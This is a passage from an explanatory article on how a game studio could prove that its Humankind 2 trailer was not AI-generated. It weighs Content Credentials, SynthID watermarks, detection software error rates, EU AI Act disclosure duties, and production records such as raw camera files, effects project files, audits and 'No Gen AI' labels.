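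The maker can get around this by storing the manifest in an online database and hiding a reference to it in the picture as an invisible watermark. The database can also be searched using a fingerprint, a compact description of the picture's appearance. More simply, a studio can put the signed master copy on its own website. Since 2024, YouTube has been able to label a video as captured with a camera, but only if the credentials arrive intact and nobody has substantially altered the footage. A trailer with a CGI tornado would not qualify, even if its makers had signed every step.

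### Watermarks

An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive an upload that strips the Content Credentials. The best known is Google DeepMind's SynthID, which Google adds to video from its Veo models.

SynthID uses two neural networks. The first changes the pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice, and the second learns to recognise the resulting pattern. Engineers train the networks together and compress, crop or recolour the marked pictures during training, so the first learns to make patterns that the second can still detect after ordinary editing. In December 2025, Google began letting people upload short videos to its Gemini app to check them for the mark.

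Finding SynthID in the Humankind 2 trailer would have been strong evidence against the studio's denial. It would not have shown that the actors were generated, because a filmed shot edited with a Google tool may also carry the mark. A mark that appeared only in the scenes with the most effects could have helped distinguish the two cases.

Finding no mark would have proved almost nothing. SynthID covers Google's models and those of a few partners, and other companies use their own marks or none. LTX Video and Wan VACE, two of the tools that Sarfraz and colleagues used for their test clips, are free to download, and anyone who runs such a model on their own computer can remove any watermarking step. People can also weaken a mark by having a second model redraw the video. And if an artist uses a generated picture only for a small patch of sky, then blurs it and adjusts its colour to match the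 shot, too little of the pattern may be left to detect.

### Detection software

Detection software looks for unintentional traces in a video. Developers train a neural network on many real and generated videos to tell the two apart. The network may pick up regular patterns that a generator's decoder leaves in fine detail, or small inconsistencies between frames. It gives each new video a score, and the user sets the threshold for calling it "AI", with the same trade-off as for human viewers.

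Detectors can do very well on the kinds of video they were trained on. *Beyond Deepfake Images* (Vahdati et al., 2024) found that detectors made for still images failed on generated video, because video generators leave different traces. A detector trained on video worked reliably, even on recompressed clips. It did poorly on video from generators it hadn't been trained on, but a few examples from a new generator were enough to improve it greatly.

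Detectors have done worse on material from social media. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) collected real and fake media that circulated online in 2024. Freely available detectors that had scored well on older test sets were much less accurate on this one. The best commercial products did better, but were still less accurate than the researchers expected a human forensic analyst to be.

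Both tests are older than the video models of 2026, so today's detectors may be better and certainly face harder material. Neither test measured how often a detector would wrongly flag a filmed trailer full of effects as AI-generated, which is the figure that matters most to a studio, and no other published test seems to report it. That rate is likely to be higher than for plain footage. Compression removes fine detail and adds regular patterns. CGI has no camera noise unless an artist adds it, and noise-removal tools smooth real skin. A detector trained mostly on simple clips has also had few real videos like this to learn from.

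Such errors could mean that most of the trailers a detector flags are not AI-generated. If one trailer in eight is AI-generated, 1,000 trailers include 125 generated ones. A detector that correctly classifies 95 per cent of each kind will flag about 119 of the 125, but also about 44 of the other 875, so about 73 per cent of the trailers it flags will be AI-generated. If effects and compression raise the false alarm rate to 20 per cent, it will wrongly flag 175 trailers, and only about 40 per cent of those it flags will be AI-generated.

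Checking a trailer shot by shot for a small generated element also makes a false alarm more likely. For example, if a trailer has 40 filmed shots and the detector has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each one, there is a 33 per cent chance that it will flag at least one, assuming the errors are independent. If someone publishes that shot without mentioning the other 39, the studio will appear to have used AI.

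A detector could still have been useful for Humankind 2 if its operator had first tested it on similar material, such as BETC trailers from before image generators became popular. Low scores for those trailers and a very high score for one scene in the new one would be a good reason to ask about that scene.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the law most likely to apply, because Amplitude and BETC are both in Paris. Article 50 creates two duties for video. Providers, the companies that offer generative AI systems, must mark the output in a form that software can read and make available a way to detect it. Deployers, the companies that use these systems for work, must tell the public when they publish a deepfake.

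The AI Omnibus, which amended the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It kept 2 August as the start date for the deepfake duty but gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks, as Reed Smith's *Always read the label* explains. Providers of new systems had to add them from August. The Polish magazine iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) also reported the December deadline.

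Amplitude showed its trailer on 25 August, between the two dates, when companies did not yet have to mark the output of video models on sale since 2025. Pictures generated before 2 August need no mark or label, and effects artists may well have finished some of their work by then.

The deepfake duty would probably not have applied to the disputed effects either. The Act defines a deepfake as AI content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "existing" to include things that could plausibly have existed. But they exclude, for example, a film in which real actors perform in front of an AI-generated background, such as the historical buildings of an ancient city. That is very close to what some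 viewers suspected here, so even if an artist had generated the whole street behind the running woman, the law would probably not have required BETC to disclose it.

If the Viking mother were AI-generated, the trailer's makers would have had to disclose it, because the Commission counts fully AI-generated actors among the elements likely to mislead an audience. They might have been allowed to do so discreetly, since the Act permits a lighter form of disclosure for works that are evidently artistic, creative or fictional, so as not to spoil them. The Commission's examples include film trailers with actors digitally made to look younger. But it leaves advertisements to be judged case by case, and a game trailer is both fiction and an advertisement.

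The duty would also have fallen on BETC, not Amplitude, if Amplitude had left the decision about AI to BETC. According to the European Commission, a company that commissions an advertisement without controlling whether and how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one.

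Providers can show that they meet the marking duty by following a voluntary code of practice. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), the code generally calls for marking content with both signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark. These resemble Content Credentials and SynthID, and can be lost or removed in the same ways.

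Some AI output still doesn't have to be marked. The Commission exempts standard editing such as noise reduction, sharpening and small colour corrections, but not inserting people or objects in a way that changes a video's meaning. Providers also don't have to mark 3D meshes, so an artist could use AI to generate a 3D longship, render it with ordinary software and produce a shot with no sign of AI.

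The law gives people who make work without AI no certificate or other way to prove it. According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*, the rules should "in theory" help people understand which content AI has touched "and which hasn't". But people could identify content AI hasn't touched only if every generated picture carried a mark and kept it. The Commission says providers don't have to record the full history of a piece of content, and the Act doesn't require cameras or ordinary editing software to record it either.

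A viewer who suspects a breach can complain to the national authority, which may ask a company how it labels its deepfakes. Such an investigation might uncover production records. But an authority would have little reason to examine a background that the company was allowed to generate without disclosing it.

### Records from the production

A studio that wants to prove its case therefore has to disclose its own files. The table compares the main options. The costs are estimates based on the work involved, because nobody seems to have published prices.

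| Record | Cost to the studio | How easily someone could fake it | What it shows about effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind-the-scenes footage | Low, if somebody filmed at the time | Short clips fairly easily, long continuous footage with difficulty | Little |
| Credits | Almost none | Easily, but the people named can object | Who could answer questions |
| Raw camera files | Low to copy, higher to clear for release | With great difficulty | Which parts of a shot somebody added |
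| Effects project files | Several days of artists' time | With difficulty, if complete | How artists made the added parts |
| Outside audit | High | With difficulty, if the auditor chooses the shots | As much as the files contain |
| "No generative AI" label | None or little | Very easily | Nothing beyond the maker's word |

Behind-the-scenes footage has to be filmed during the shoot. Amplitude had some, but a studio that didn't think to film any would have to rely on whatever the crew had on their phones. The footage is also becoming easier to imitate, because a video model can generate a few seconds of people standing around a camera as easily as a shot of Vikings. Longer takes are safer evidence, especially if they show the same performance as the finished trailer from another angle.

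Credits are easy to write and are useful mainly because they identify witnesses. The figures that RIKUSYO reported add up to at least 275 actors, extras and crew. If the footage were fake and each of them independently had a 1 per cent chance of saying so in public, the chance that at least one would speak out would be about 94 per cent. BETC's credits name five people at the effects company. If those five knew of a generated sky and each had the same 1 per cent chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 5 per cent. Three months of silence is therefore good evidence that the shoot took place, but much weaker evidence about the effects.

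Raw camera files are the camera's unedited recordings. World Press Photo asks for the equivalent when a photograph reaches the later rounds of its contest. Raw video is hard to fake because a three-day shoot produces hours of continuous takes, with clapperboards, mistakes, instructions from the director and matching timecodes. Each camera sensor also leaves a faint, fixed pattern of noise because some of its pixels are slightly more sensitive than others. A forensic analyst can compare this pattern with test footage from the same camera.

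A studio could publish the complete take of a single disputed shot next to the finished version, without releasing everything else. Anything that appears only in the finished version was added in post-production, so critics would know which parts to ask about. For the running woman, the comparison would show how much of the street was a set, but not how artists made the rest.

To establish how a shot was made, somebody has to look at the effects project files. A compositing project lists every layer in a shot, where it came from and what the artist did to it. For the CGI tornado, there should also be a 3D scene, the settings for the dust simulation, several rejected versions and records of how long the rendering took. An AI-generated clip would usually appear in the project as a single finished video with no 3D scene. A complete set of files would be hard to fake later, because they would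 have to reproduce the published shot.

Effects companies often publish a shorter version of this evidence, called a breakdown, that shows a shot's layers one after another. A breakdown of the tornado and the view from orbit would probably have settled most of the remaining doubts about the trailer. It would not have been conclusive, because AI can also generate layers and the company chooses which shots to show. System 3 also chose what to include in its account of its James Pond artwork, and viewers rejected that account.

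Companies have legitimate reasons not to publish project files, which may contain licensed models, actors' unfinished performances or methods that competitors would like to copy. An outside auditor could inspect the files in confidence, question the artists and report only the result.

The auditor should choose the shots and would have to check many of them. If a trailer has 60 shots with effects and three contain something generated, an auditor who examines ten at random has a 43 per cent chance of finding at least one of the three. Examining 30 raises the chance to 88 per cent. An auditor could be certain of finding a single generated patch only by checking all 60 shots, and only if the files recorded it. No one appears to have audited a game trailer in this way, and Amplitude had little reason to pay for an audit once the anger had faded.

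Labels are the easiest kind of evidence for makers to provide. The closing credits of the horror film *Heretic* (2024) include a statement that its makers used no generative AI, and the television series *Pluribus* (2025) has a credit stating that humans made it. The British studio Polygon Treehouse designed a "No Gen AI" seal that other game developers can use for free. The Authors Guild in the United States offers a "Human Authored" mark to writers who register a book and sign an agreement.

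All four depend on what the maker declares. They still have some value, because a company that puts a false statement in its credits risks more embarrassment than one that stays silent, and the Authors Guild can take action against a writer who misuses its mark. BETC's written denial serves much the same purpose as a label. A label may also leave it unclear, as the denial does, whether tools such as grain removal count.

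Random audits would make a label more believable, but somebody would have to pay for them. A large publisher could easily afford them, while a small developer, which has more to lose from a false accusation, probably could not.
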